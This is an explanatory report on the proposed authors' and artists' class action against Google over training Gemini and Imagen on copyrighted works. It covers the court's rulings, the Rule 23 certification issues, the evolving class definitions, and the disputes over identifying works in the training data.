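# The proposed class action by authors and illustrators against Google over the training of Gemini

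## What is the lawsuit about, and what has the court been asked to decide?

*In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* is a copyright suit in the federal district court in San Jose, California. Eight writers and visual artists say that Google copied their registered works without permission to train Gemini, the family of AI models behind its chatbot, and several earlier models. The suit is a proposed class action because they want to sue on behalf of many other copyright owners with the same kind of claim, as well as for themselves. A judge must first agree that the case may proceed on behalf of the whole group, a decision called class certification. The eight asked for certification on 15 October 2025, and Judge Eumi K. Lee heard argument on 20 February 2026.

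The judge had not ruled on class certification by 19 October 2026. That day, both sides responded to a request by seven textbook authors to join the case, and both treated certification as undecided. The lead lawyers for the writers and artists suggested that the judge could make the textbook authors wait until 60 days after she rules on certification, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

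When the plaintiffs filed their motion, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, counted 52 of them and only one earlier request for class certification. That request was in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the judge certified a class of book authors.

### The people suing

Eight named plaintiffs brought the suit and are asking to represent everyone else in the class. Three are writers. Steve Almond wrote *Candyfreak*, about the American chocolate business, and the novel *All the Secrets of the World*. Burl Barer writes true crime. Jill Leovy is a journalist who wrote *Ghettoside*, about murder in Los Angeles. The other five are visual artists. Sarah Andersen draws the *Sarah's Scribbles* comics, Hope Larson makes graphic novels such as *Chiggers*, Jessica Fink is a cartoonist, Connie McLennan illustrates children's books, and Jingna Zhang is a photographer.

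Each plaintiff has to identify particular works. In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024), Almond lists nine literary works with registered copyrights and says that Google copied at least six of them. Andersen says that Google copied at least five of hers. Kirsten Hubbard and Mike Lemos also joined that complaint but are not among the eight people now asking to represent the class.

Judge Lee, a Biden appointee, also presides over *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, another copyright suit against an AI company. Google LLC is the only one of the three original defendants left in the Gemini case.

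### From everything on the internet to one copyright claim

The case began on 11 July 2023 as *J.L. v. Alphabet*. Eight anonymous plaintiffs sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and the AI subsidiary DeepMind under California's unfair competition law, privacy law and copyright law. The complaint opened by accusing Google of "secretly stealing" everything hundreds of millions of Americans had ever made and put online. The plaintiffs also accused Google of taking data from private Gmail accounts, as Mealey's reported in *Google Accused Of Stealing Data From Gmail Accounts To Train AI Chatbot* (2023). They alleged nearly $5 billion in damages and wanted outside oversight of Google's data collection, according to Akin Gump's *Class Action Suit Challenges Google Data Scraping and AI Use* (2023). Fortune (2023) called the claims broad.

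In September 2023 the plaintiffs narrowed the suit by dropping Alphabet and DeepMind, as Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet* records. J.L. continued under her own name, Jill Leovy. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who then had the case, dismissed the amended complaint but let the plaintiffs file another. She relied on concerns that another judge had raised about *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a suit with overlapping plaintiffs, lawyers and claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy* (2025).

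On 26 April 2024, Zhang, Andersen, Larson and Fink filed a second, much narrower suit, *Zhang v. Google*, over Google's image generator, Imagen. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm that tracks these cases, described it as a plain copyright claim alleging that Google had trained Imagen on the artists' work without authorisation. The court joined the two suits, and on 20 December 2024 the writers and artists filed a single complaint, which no longer included the emails or the unfair competition theory. It contained only a claim of direct copyright infringement against Google and a claim that Alphabet, now back in the case, was answerable for what its subsidiary had done.

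This narrowing probably helped the plaintiffs' chances of certification, because complaints as varied as lost privacy, scraped posts and copied novels would be very hard to try together. The plaintiffs' lawyers now rely heavily on the fact that the class has one claim under one statute. Google asked Judge Lee to strike the description of the class from the new complaint and to dismiss the claims. She struck the first class definition in April 2025 because a person would have belonged to the class only if that person's claim succeeded. She did not rule on the claims until September, and her decision depended on how the plaintiffs had connected their works to Google's models.

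### Why training a model makes copies

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to predict text. To train one, a developer first collects an enormous quantity of writing, much of it with software that fetches web pages. Other software cleans the text, removes duplicates and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training program compares that prediction with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this process across trillions of tokens.

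Imagen is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns from captioned pictures. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program then measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters. After enough training, the model can start with pure noise and a new caption, and remove the noise step by step until a picture emerges.

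A computer must copy a work to train a model on it. Fetching a book saves a file to disk. Cleaning and splitting the text creates another version, and each pass of training loads parts of that version into many processors' memory. In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs describe three kinds of copy: one made when Google collects the data, a series made during training, and a last one that stays in the finished model's parameters.

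The first two claims follow more or less directly from how the technology works. The last is much more contestable. A model's parameters do not store books as separate files, and although models can sometimes reproduce passages word for word, that does not establish that every work in the training data is retained in the model. The plaintiffs do not need to prove this, however. If Google made even one unauthorised copy of a registered book while assembling a dataset, that is copying under the statute, and Google then needs a licence or a defence.

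The plaintiffs say Google trained Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on 1.56 trillion words, a figure from Google's own paper on its LaMDA model. They call LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion pairs of images and captions, a "likely" training dataset for Imagen. They say Almond's books were on Z-Library and other websites that offered pirated books, and that those websites were sources for C4 and Infiniset, two text datasets on which Google trained Gemini. They also say Andersen's cartoons appear in LAION-400M, a smaller collection that LAION-5B contains.

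Each of those inferences includes an unproven step. A book's presence on a website does not prove that a crawler downloaded that particular file, and "likely" is a guess about what Google used. But plaintiffs file a complaint before they have seen Google's evidence, and inferences of this sort can be enough at that stage.

The two sides also disagree about which parts of training the case covers. In a joint letter in October 2025, the plaintiffs asked for datasets from every stage: the long first run (pre-training), the smaller later rounds that refine a model, and the test runs in which engineers change the data to see how performance changes. Google answered that the case concerns only pre-training, as Law360 reported in *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025). It also said that all but one of the additional datasets were never used to train the models at issue.

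### The September 2025 ruling

When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes for now that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. Judge Lee applied that standard and let the infringement claims proceed for six of the sixteen products in the complaint: the language models PaLM, GLaM and LaMDA, the chatbot Bard, Gemini, and Imagen.

She dismissed the claims about the other ten models: Gemma and its variants CodeGemma, PaliGemma and RecurrentGemma, along with Chirp, Codey, LearnLM, MedLM, SecLM and Veo. She wrote that the complaint contained no factual allegations about any of them, according to Law360. The plaintiffs had named the ten only once, in a long list of apparently every generative model Google had ever developed, and had not alleged that any of their works were in the training data for those models. For Gemini and Imagen,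 they had at least outlined a connection from a work to a dataset to a model.

Alphabet left the case for a different reason. The plaintiffs accused it of vicarious infringement, which means profiting from someone else's infringement while having the power to stop it. They needed facts showing that Alphabet had the legal right and practical ability to limit what Google copied, and a direct financial interest in the copying. Sterne Kessler's *Vicarious Liability and AI* explains the judge's reasoning. Courts applying this test to online services have asked whether the operator could technically detect and stop infringement by its users. The plaintiffs did not allege that Alphabet had any comparable ability, or that it took part in choosing datasets or training models. They relied on shared executives, common financial incentives and strategic oversight, all of which are ordinary between a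 parent company and its subsidiary. Judge Lee found no basis in the Copyright Act for holding a parent liable on that alone, which would make every parent company automatically liable for its subsidiaries' infringement.

She dismissed both sets of claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot simply plead them again with better facts. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) emphasized Google's gains, while ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee dismisses some infringement claims by visual creators on some models* (2025) guessed that the plaintiffs were probably happy. The blog's reading seems more accurate, because the plaintiffs had said almost nothing about the ten products removed from the case, and Gemini stayed in it.

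The plaintiffs changed the list slightly a month later, in their request for certification. They named GLaM, LaMDA, PaLM, ULM/PaLM 2, Imagen and Gemini, and called these the At-Issue Models. They added PaLM 2 and no longer listed Bard separately. This may be a smaller change than it looks, since Bard was a product and PaLM 2 was one of the models that ran it.

### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

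To prove copyright infringement, a plaintiff must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. Anyone may use the facts and ideas in a work, because copyright protects only the way the author expresses them.

Proof of both elements does not settle the matter, because American law permits some copying without permission under the heading of fair use. It is a defence, so Google carries the burden of establishing it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

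1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), the central issue in the dozens of suits against AI developers is still whether training on unlicensed works is fair use. The certification motion asks Judge Lee to decide only whether a court could resolve that question, along with ownership and copying, for a very large number of people in one proceeding.

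### How Rule 23 works

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for certifying a class. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers, Lesley Weaver and Joseph Saveri, go through them in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025), a heavily redacted document that proposes two main classes: one for owners of registered books, the other for owners of registered images. A class has to meet all four conditions of Rule 23(a):

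- Numerosity. The members must be so many that adding each of them to the suit as a plaintiff would be impracticable. Nobody has a firm count here. The plaintiffs' lawyers speak of tens of thousands of individual actions, while Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) mentions potentially millions of claims.
- Commonality. There must be questions of law or fact that the members share. The Supreme Court tightened this in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011): it is the answer that counts, and a single answer has to settle something central to every member's claim.
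- Typicality. The claims of the named plaintiffs must resemble those of the people they want to represent. If Google has an unusual defence against Larson, say, her trial might tell a court little about anyone else's.
- Adequacy. The named plaintiffs and their lawyers must be able to protect the whole class, without interests that conflict with those of other members.

The class must meet these four conditions and also fit one of the types in Rule 23(b). The plaintiffs invoke two of these types because they want two kinds of remedy.

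Rule 23(b)(2) is for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. It applies where the defendant has treated the whole class in the same way, so that one order would suit every member. At the February hearing, the plaintiffs said they wanted Google to be open about its attempts to use copyrighted work and to get the owner's consent first. Under *Dukes*, they cannot use this rule to seek individual awards of money.

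To seek money as a class, the plaintiffs need Rule 23(b)(3), which is harder to satisfy because it adds two conditions. The questions common to the class must outweigh those that differ from member to member (predominance), and a class action must be better than the other available ways of deciding the claims (superiority). Members of a (b)(3) class must also receive notice and a chance to opt out, because the result will bind those who don't.

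Predominance depends on whether the questions common to the class outweigh the individual ones. Copying is a common question if an engineer's testimony about how Google assembled a dataset would help to prove it for every owner at once. Ownership is an individual question if the jury would have to read each author's publishing contract to learn who holds the rights, and enough questions like that could take over the trial. The *Motion for Class Certification* asserts that each element of infringement depends on Google's conduct and not on that of any class member. This is much more plausible for copying than for ownership, which depends on registrations and on agreements that Google had no part in.

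The plaintiffs argue that a class action is superior to individual suits mainly because of cost. They say a copyright suit against a company of Google's size would probably cost a single author more than it could bring in, so without a class most copyright owners would never sue. That seems right for an illustrator with a handful of registered drawings, but the argument is weaker for a large publisher, which can pay for its own lawyers.

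If Judge Lee finds the entire case too varied to certify, the plaintiffs ask her to certify at least the elements of the copyright claim and leave the rest for later. Under Rule 23(c)(4), a judge may certify particular issues instead of whole claims.

### What certification would and would not decide

The plaintiffs must prove that they meet these conditions by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, set that standard in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), a price-fixing case. The burden is heavier than the one the plaintiffs met in September 2025, when they only had to make plausible allegations. Because they now need evidence, both sides have hired experts, and the plaintiffs tried to exclude the testimony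 of two of Google's.

Under *Olean*, the plaintiffs have to show only that their common evidence can answer a question for the entire class, not that the answer will favor them. A judge may consider the merits only as far as the Rule 23 conditions require.

The decision on certification would not settle whether Google infringed anyone's copyright. If the court certifies the class, Google could still win on fair use against all its members, which might be better for Google than winning against eight people. If the court refuses, Almond, Andersen and the others would still have their own claims, and everyone else would have to consider suing separately.

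The hearing on 20 February 2026 lasted about four hours. *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google argued it had acquired the books and images legitimately, while the plaintiffs insisted on their single central claim. Judge Lee said that the language in which Google claims rights over uploaded work had "set me on my heels." But she also struggled with whether it would be practical, or even possible, to sort the claims of potentially thousands of authors and artists into classes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026).

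Shortly before the hearing, the judge had paused discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, until she rules. ChatGPT Is Eating the World tentatively took this as a possible good sign for Google. It is weak evidence, because an undecided judge would also have an obvious reason to spare both sides the expense of preparing a case whose size nobody knows.

The judge was more visibly troubled by the wording of the classes. It had changed during the briefing, and she had told the plaintiffs to supply a precise definition before the hearing. At the hearing, she was still asking for one. "I need to know what you are asking me to certify," she told their lawyers, according to Courthouse News Service.

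## Who would belong to the class?

The plaintiffs have described the class in several ways since December 2024, and each version would include different people. The wording matters because the outcome, good or bad, would bind every member who had not opted out.

In the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs proposed a single class. A person or company had to meet four conditions to belong:

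1. They have their permanent home in the United States.
2. They own a valid copyright registration for at least one work.
3. Google infringed their rights in that work, without a licence, in order to train its generative AI models.
4. They held the registration before Google used the work.

The class period began on 1 January 2017, though the plaintiffs suspected that the copying had started earlier and reserved the right to change the date. They excluded Google, its affiliates and its staff from the class, along with government bodies, the judges and their families.

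### Why the judge struck the first definition

The third condition was the problem, because it depends on whether Google infringed anyone's rights, which the trial is supposed to decide. If the court found that training Gemini was fair use, there would be no infringement, so nobody would meet the condition and the class would have no members. The judgment would then bind only the named plaintiffs, and any other novelist could still bring the same claim against Google. But if the plaintiffs won, that novelist would be a member of the class and would share in the award.

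Lawyers call this a fail-safe class. The court also could not notify the members if nobody knew who they were until the case was over.

Judge Lee struck the definition on 21 April 2025 because she could not tell who belonged "without deciding the merits of each potential class member's claim," as National Law Review's *Too Classy for This Suit* (2025) quotes her. She would have had to decide whether each registration was valid, whether Google had infringed the work, and whether fair use or a licence excused it. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a class with the same defect in *Kamar v. Radio Shack* (2010).

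Judge Lee gave the plaintiffs fourteen days to amend and pointed to a replacement definition that they had already proposed. It covered everyone domiciled in the United States who owned a US copyright in any work that Google used to train its generative AI models during the class period. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail-safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit* (2025), she considered these criteria objective because a court can check ownership and use without deciding whether the use was lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rejects Artists' Class Definition in Google AI Lawsuit* (2025) described her agreement as tentative and noted that the change would not reset the schedule. Google objected to the new wording too, but she found that challenge premature, according to Mealey's *Judge Strikes Class Claims From Google AI Copyright Suit, Allows Amendment* (2025).

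The replacement definition removed the circularity but made the class enormous. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, and the new wording did not require registration, so anyone in the country whose blog post or holiday photo ended up in the training data would have belonged. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who faced a similar problem in a privacy case about Google's advertising auctions, called avoiding both an overbroad class and a fail-safe one "more of an art than a science."

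### The October 2025 definitions

Six months later, in the *Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs proposed two main classes and three subclasses.

The Books Class consists of the "legal or beneficial owners" of registered copyrights in books. A legal owner holds the copyright, while a beneficial owner has given it up but still earns from the work, like a novelist who assigned it to a publisher in return for royalties. A single book can therefore have two class members, or more if it has several authors. In October 2026, the plaintiffs' lead lawyers opposed the textbook authors' request to lead a subclass of their own, arguing that owners of textbook copyrights already fall within the Books Class as beneficial owners, PayAuthors reported.

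The work must have an International Standard Book Number (ISBN), which identifies a particular edition of a book. ISBNs make books much easier to list than other material on the internet. The requirement excludes newspaper articles and blog posts. It also excludes many self-published e-books, because Amazon does not require an ISBN for a Kindle edition.

Google must also have "downloaded and/or ingested" the book to develop one of the At-Issue Models "or their descendants." The word "downloaded" could cover a book that Google saved for this purpose but filtered out before training. The plaintiffs do not define "descendants" in the proposed class, which could cause problems. LearnLM, Google's model for education, looks like a descendant because Google built it on Gemini, which is still in the case. But Judge Lee had dismissed the claims about LearnLM a month before the motion.

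The three subclasses divide the books by where Google got them. The plaintiffs blacked out the names of two subclasses in the public version, which shows only that each covers books from one particular source. The third, the Pirated Books Subclass, covers books whose recorded web addresses lead back to shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute books without the rightsholders' permission. The plaintiffs say that such sites collect books from users' uploads, scans of printed copies, and publishers' databases accessed with stolen passwords.

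Elsewhere in the motion, the plaintiffs say that Google had three main sources of high-quality content, which probably correspond to the three subclasses. If Judge Lee thinks a book from a pirate site raises different questions from a book that a publisher supplied, she could still certify one group without the other. The groups may overlap, though, since Google could have obtained the same novel from several places.

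The Images Class covers owners of registered two-dimensional images, including drawings, paintings and photographs, that Google used to develop Imagen or Gemini. It has no subclasses, and its definition includes no identifier equivalent to an ISBN. Of the eight named plaintiffs, Almond, Barer and Leovy would represent the Books Class, and Andersen, Fink, McLennan and Zhang would represent the Images Class. Larson, who writes and draws her graphic novels, would represent both.

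The plaintiffs exclude works that Google has an express licence to use for its "artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies." They say Google has signed such contracts with some rightsholders. The exclusion does not seem to cover general permissions, such as the terms people accept when they upload files to a Google service. Google argues that many of these permissions also allow training, and that dispute bears on whether the court can try the claims together.

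The new wording is, for the most part, no longer fail-safe. If Google won on fair use, the Books Class would still include the people who own registered books that Google used, and the judgment would bind them. The plaintiffs also dropped the word "valid" from the registration requirement, so membership depends on an entry in the Copyright Office's records and not on whether the copyright would survive a challenge.

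The licence exclusion is more of a problem, because Judge Lee had named licences among the questions she could not decide in advance. Somebody would have to read Google's contracts to learn whose works are excluded. But checking for an express AI licence is much simpler than deciding whether a broader agreement permits training.

The plaintiffs add that they do not need a list of members yet. They cite *True Health Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2018) for the point that the Ninth Circuit does not separately require members to be identifiable at this stage. They still have to show how a court could eventually match registered works to Google's training data, which is harder than defining the class.

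### Why the registration dates matter

For both classes, the owner must have registered the work within five years of publication and "before being trained on by Google," or else no more than three months after the work came out. The wording is ungrammatical, but it makes sense when read with two provisions of the Copyright Act.

Under 17 U.S.C. 410(c), a registration made before publication or within five years after it is initial evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, including the name of the owner. The other side can rebut that evidence. For a later registration, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves. This matters in a class action because timely registrations let the plaintiffs offer the Copyright Office's records as a starting point for every work, when they might otherwise have to prove validity one book at a time.

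17 U.S.C. 412 limits statutory damages, which a court awards for each infringed work, within a range set by law, without proof of actual loss. An owner generally cannot get them if the infringement began before registration. The exception is for a published work that the owner registered within three months of publication, and it protects an author whose new book is copied in its first weeks. This exception explains the final part of the plaintiffs' sentence. Because three months is less than five years, the three-month alternative matters only when Google trained on a work before its owner registered it.

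Four invented works show how the limits operate. Suppose Google used all of them to train Gemini in 2023.

- A novel came out in 2016 with an ISBN, and the publisher registered it two months later. It is in the Books Class. If the publisher holds the copyright and pays the novelist royalties, both are members.
- Another novel came out in 2010, but the author did not register it until 2017. Seven years is too long, so it is out. The author could still sue alone and could even ask for statutory damages, because the registration came well before the training. She would lack the benefit of section 410(c).
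- A web comic appeared in 2022, and the artist never registered it. It is out of the Images Class. Registering it in 2026 would meet the five-year limit but would still come after the training. An American artist would have to register before suing over it at all, and section 412 would then rule out statutory damages for that copying.
- A photographer published a picture in 2018 and registered it the next month. Her agency later gave Google an express licence to use it for AI. The picture meets every registration requirement, but the licence puts it out.

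The class definition covers only one of the four. The replacement definition that Judge Lee tentatively accepted in April 2025 would have covered all four if their owners lived in the United States.

Real works will be harder to sort than these. The plaintiffs say that everyone asking to represent the classes registered the relevant works within five years of publication. At the February 2026 hearing, Google's lawyer David Kramer pointed out that Andersen had published work on Twitter before registering it, Courthouse News Service reported. That alone would not exclude her, since she had five years to register as long as she did so before Google trained on the work. But the definition is weak for visual artists because both time limits run from the date of publication, and courts have disagreed about whether posting a picture online counts as publication. The definition also doesn't clearly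 cover a drawing that an artist registered but never published.

Google trained its models over several years. In their class definition, the plaintiffs also do not specify which date counts if an author registered a book after Google had used it for LaMDA but before Google used it for Gemini.

### Google asks for sanctions

Google objected to how the definitions had changed as well as to their content. On 20 November 2025 it filed a motion for sanctions, accusing the plaintiffs of "class-litigation-by-ambush." It argued that the two classes and three subclasses differed "wildly" from the complaint and that the plaintiffs had violated a court order by broadening the class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

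Google also called the change a "midnight switch" and asked Judge Lee to strike the class allegations with prejudice, as Mealey's reported in *Google Accuses AI Copyright Plaintiffs Of 'Litigation-By-Ambush'* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World called the request "aggressive" in *Google aggressively seeks sanctions v. Plaintiffs in AI lawsuit*. If the judge agreed, eight people would be left suing for themselves and could not propose a class again.

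The three versions do differ considerably:

| | December 2024 | April 2025 replacement | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' home | United States | United States | Anywhere |
| Members' interest in the work | Own a registration | Own a copyright | Legal or beneficial ownership |
| Kind of work | Any registered work | Any work | Books with an ISBN; two-dimensional images |
| Time of registration | Before Google's use | No requirement | Within five years of publication and before training, or within three months of publication |
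| Models | Google's generative AI models | Google's generative AI models | The At-Issue Models and their descendants |
| Works licensed to Google | Out, because membership required infringement | In | Out if the licence expressly covers AI |

Google has a point about who can be a member. The Books Class includes Canadian novelists with a US registration, whom both earlier versions left out. It also explicitly mentions beneficial owners, which brings in authors who had signed their copyrights away. The plaintiffs also dropped the 2017 starting date and the exclusion for government bodies.

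Unlike the April replacement, the October definitions leave out nearly all works on the internet, and most of their limits make the class smaller. This hardly seems an unfair surprise to Google, although Google could fairly complain that it had spent months gathering evidence about a class the plaintiffs no longer wanted.

The plaintiffs kept the At-Issue Models in their proposed class definition when they filed their reply in support of certification at the end of December. The class would include owners of works that Google downloaded to develop those models or their descendants, according to MLex's *US copyright plaintiffs reply to support of class certification against Google* (2025).

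At the hearing, the argument over sanctions was mostly about procedure. Judge Lee's standing orders, her rules for cases before her, required the two sides to confer, and Google said the plaintiffs had enlarged the class without doing so. Lesley Weaver, speaking for the plaintiffs, said that in thirty years of practice she had never had to confer about a class definition. "I was troubled, I will be frank, by the failure to meet and confer," the judge said, adding that thinking a meeting futile was no reason to disregard a judge's order.

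### What the plaintiffs asked for in February 2026

Judge Lee told the plaintiffs to define the class precisely, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Judge Lee instructs Plaintiffs in AI copyright suit v. Google to define*. The plaintiffs responded by filing a set of proposed classes. In *Will Judge Lee certify a class action v. Google in AI suit?*, the blog found it "somewhat unclear which are alternatives." It presumed that the plaintiffs wanted at least two classes, one for book authors and one for visual creators, and noted that some of the definitions were broader still. Alternatives are common in these motions because a judge who rejects a broad class may accept a narrow one, but they are much less useful if the judge cannot tell which definitions are alternatives.

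When the judge asked at the hearing what she was supposed to certify, Weaver's answer matched none of the earlier versions. As Courthouse News Service paraphrased it, the class would be copyright owners who had "knowingly or unknowingly" uploaded work to Google, which then used it for training without their consent. The October definitions do not mention uploading, so a pirated novel belongs in the Books Class even if its author never sent Google anything.

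The paraphrase may misstate what Weaver said. If it is accurate, Weaver described the class in a risky way, because people who upload files to Google accept its terms of service, and Kramer argued at the same hearing that those terms gave Google permission. Kramer also asked how anyone could know which works were covered.

Judge Lee did not rule on sanctions that day, and there is no sign that she has since. *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*, a running index of posts about the case on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed no decision on the motion as of 5 December 2026, though a blog can miss an order. As of 19 October, she cannot have granted everything Google asked for, because both sides were still treating class certification as an open question, and striking the class allegations with prejudice would have left no class to certify.

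## Can anyone tell whose works were used?

A registered novel with an ISBN belongs in the Books Class only if Google used it to develop one of the At-Issue Models. The novelist has no way to check, because Google does not publish its training data. To represent people like her, the plaintiffs need a way to find particular works in that data, and evidence of copying that would apply to every class member. They relied mainly on David Doermann, a computer scientist who described how Google handles training data, and Meredith McCarron, who led a team that searched it.

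### A book's path through training

Doermann used Google's internal documents to describe a process with five stages, which the plaintiffs summarise in the *Motion for Class Certification*. A novel that went all the way through would pass them in this order:

1. Acquisition, which the plaintiffs also call ingestion. Google downloads a file or web page that contains the novel and stores it.
2. Processing. Software cleans the text, removes duplicates and converts the rest into a form suitable for training.
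3. Pretraining. The model goes through the whole dataset several times. Engineers call each full pass an epoch.
4. Evaluation. Engineers test how well the model performs.
5. Fine-tuning. Engineers train the resulting base model further to refine what it can do.

The plaintiffs say Google used copyrighted material without permission at every stage and that each use was a violation. This is easy to accept for the first three stages, but it is less obvious why anyone would need a whole novel to evaluate a model, and the plaintiffs blacked out the example they give. Google says the case covers only pretraining. If Judge Lee agrees, an author whose novel Google downloaded but filtered out before training would have no claim in this case.

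Doermann says every piece of data goes through the same steps, which would make copying a question common to the class. He is probably right, since Google could hardly make a separate decision about each novel when processing trillions of words. But this does not show which novels went through those steps.

Removing duplicates from training data can make works harder to trace. If Google's data included the same novel from a pirate site and a legitimate one, the software might keep either copy. The web address attached to that copy could determine whether the author belongs in the Pirated Books Subclass.

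### How McCarron's team searched the data

McCarron's team examined sample training datasets that Google made available for inspection. The plaintiffs say her method can identify their own works and those of other class members. It uses the contents of the datasets, the web addresses recorded with them, ISBNs and the Copyright Office's registration records.

The plaintiffs have not made public exactly how she combined these, but what each could contribute is fairly clear. A registration record supplies a title, a claimed owner and a date. An ISBN helps distinguish between books with the same title. A web address shows where a crawler found a piece of text, and the text itself can confirm that it came from the book.

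Each kind of evidence has limits. Publishers usually give the hardback, paperback and e-book of one novel different ISBNs, so a search for one could miss the others. Text scraped from a website may lack the page that showed the ISBN. A web address may lead to a review that quotes only two paragraphs of the novel. Comparing long passages from each book with the data would solve much of this, but someone would need a copy of each book.

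Readers of the public version cannot judge how well McCarron dealt with these problems. Judge Lee's *Order Authorizing Omnibus Sealing Motion* (2025) allowed both sides to file certification exhibits and briefs provisionally under seal and argue later, in one combined motion, about what should stay secret, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

The plaintiffs say that they can identify all class members from official copyright registrations and a second kind of record, which they blacked out. Presumably the second kind connects registered works to Google's data, which is the difficult step. The plaintiffs also blacked out what the team found in the sample datasets and how many works it had identified. There is no public figure for how often the method matches the wrong book or misses the right one. But Judge Lee can read the full report, so the redactions don't suggest that the evidence is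 weak.

The plaintiffs also describe a tool that Google began developing at the end of 2022. They say Google refused to disclose its details, and they argue that its existence helps prove what Google knew and intended. The plaintiffs blacked out what the tool does, but if it detects copyrighted works, it might also help identify class members.

### Why pictures are harder to match

McCarron's report covers images as well as books, and the plaintiffs blacked out those findings too. Images are harder to identify than books because they have no ISBN and often no consistent title. A cartoon may appear on hundreds of websites with the artist's signature cropped off, and its caption in a training dataset may describe the picture without naming the artist.

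Software can recognise a resized or slightly cropped picture by computing a short numerical fingerprint from it and looking for close matches. This should work well for Andersen or Zhang, who can provide their originals. For artists who are not named plaintiffs, somebody would first have to obtain the pictures, and the Copyright Office's online catalogue describes works but doesn't display them. One registration can also cover hundreds of photographs, so even a complete list of registrations would not list every image.

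A court could deal with this by letting artists submit their pictures after certification and having each one checked against Google's data. That could work if Google kept the image files, but it would be less reliable if only a list of links remained, which is how LAION distributes its collections. Web pages disappear, and a site's owner can replace the picture at an address. The plaintiffs would also have to show that Google used LAION-5B.

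### Did Google train on pirated books?

The plaintiffs allege that Google's datasets include books from shadow libraries such as LibGen and Z-Library. In the certification motion, they say Google's teams copied pirated material "at massive scale." Judge Lee has not decided whether this happened, because her September 2025 ruling addressed only the complaint.

The allegation seems to depend largely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by automated software. The writers appear to argue that Common Crawl copied pirated books and that Google then used its archive to make the Infiniset and C4 datasets, according to *The shadowy allegations v. Google asserted by book authors, now publishers* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Two publishers, Cengage and Hachette, made a similar allegation when they asked to join the case in January 2026. The blog distinguishes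 this from the accusations against Anthropic and Meta, which allegedly downloaded books directly from shadow libraries.

Google has admitted creating Infiniset and C4. In its answer to the complaint, it said it lacked enough knowledge to form a belief about the related allegations, such as whether Common Crawl had collected pirated books. This counts as a denial under the federal rules.

Google may have admitted more in a document the public cannot see. In the *Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs say the sample data "confirms" something about shadow libraries. They cite Google's response to a request for admission, which is a written demand that the other side admit or deny a fact. They blacked out both the claim and the response, which could be a full admission, a partial one or a carefully worded refusal.

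ChatGPT Is Eating the World doubts that Google acquired books from shadow libraries, because Google had already scanned about 40 million books for Google Books. The blog calls this a hunch and has not confirmed it. The reasoning is fairly persuasive about deliberate downloading, but it does little to show that Google's web data was free of pirated books, since a company with its own huge library could still use a web archive containing LibGen pages.

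The Pirated Books Subclass does not depend on whether anyone at Google chose to use a shadow library, because a crawler could have recorded the site's address without such a choice. Google's intent may matter much more for fair use and the size of any award.

### The fight over access to the data

The plaintiffs began 2025 with almost no information about what Google had used. In the *Joint Mid Discovery case management statement* (2025), they said Google would not reveal even the size of its datasets until the court entered an order protecting confidential evidence, which it did on 4 April. Later that month, they received basic information about the contents of some training data.

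Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, also let Google look for information about the writers. In May she ordered them to provide the email addresses they had used for Google accounts, according to MLex's *US judge gives Google access to writers' e-mail addresses* (2025). Google could use the addresses to find out which services the writers had uploaded work to and what terms they had accepted.

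The plaintiffs chose 23 datasets to inspect. In a September brief opposing a longer schedule, Google (2025) said that four of them had no connection to the models in the case and that it had made the other 19 available on its own servers by 10 July. Those 19 came to about 1.5 petabytes, or 1.5 million gigabytes. Some of McCarron's searches ran for about 23 hours, and the system sometimes froze. Each side blamed the other for the delays.

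By then the plaintiffs' certification motion was due in only a month, and they asked for three more months. Judge Lee gave them 45 days in her *Order Amending Case Schedule* (2025) of 5 August. She had told them in December 2024 to focus on the evidence they needed for certification. Instead, she wrote, they had "wasted time on distractions," including the fail-safe class definition and overbroad demands for evidence. She noted that the authors suing Anthropic had asked for certification less than six months after their first case management conference.

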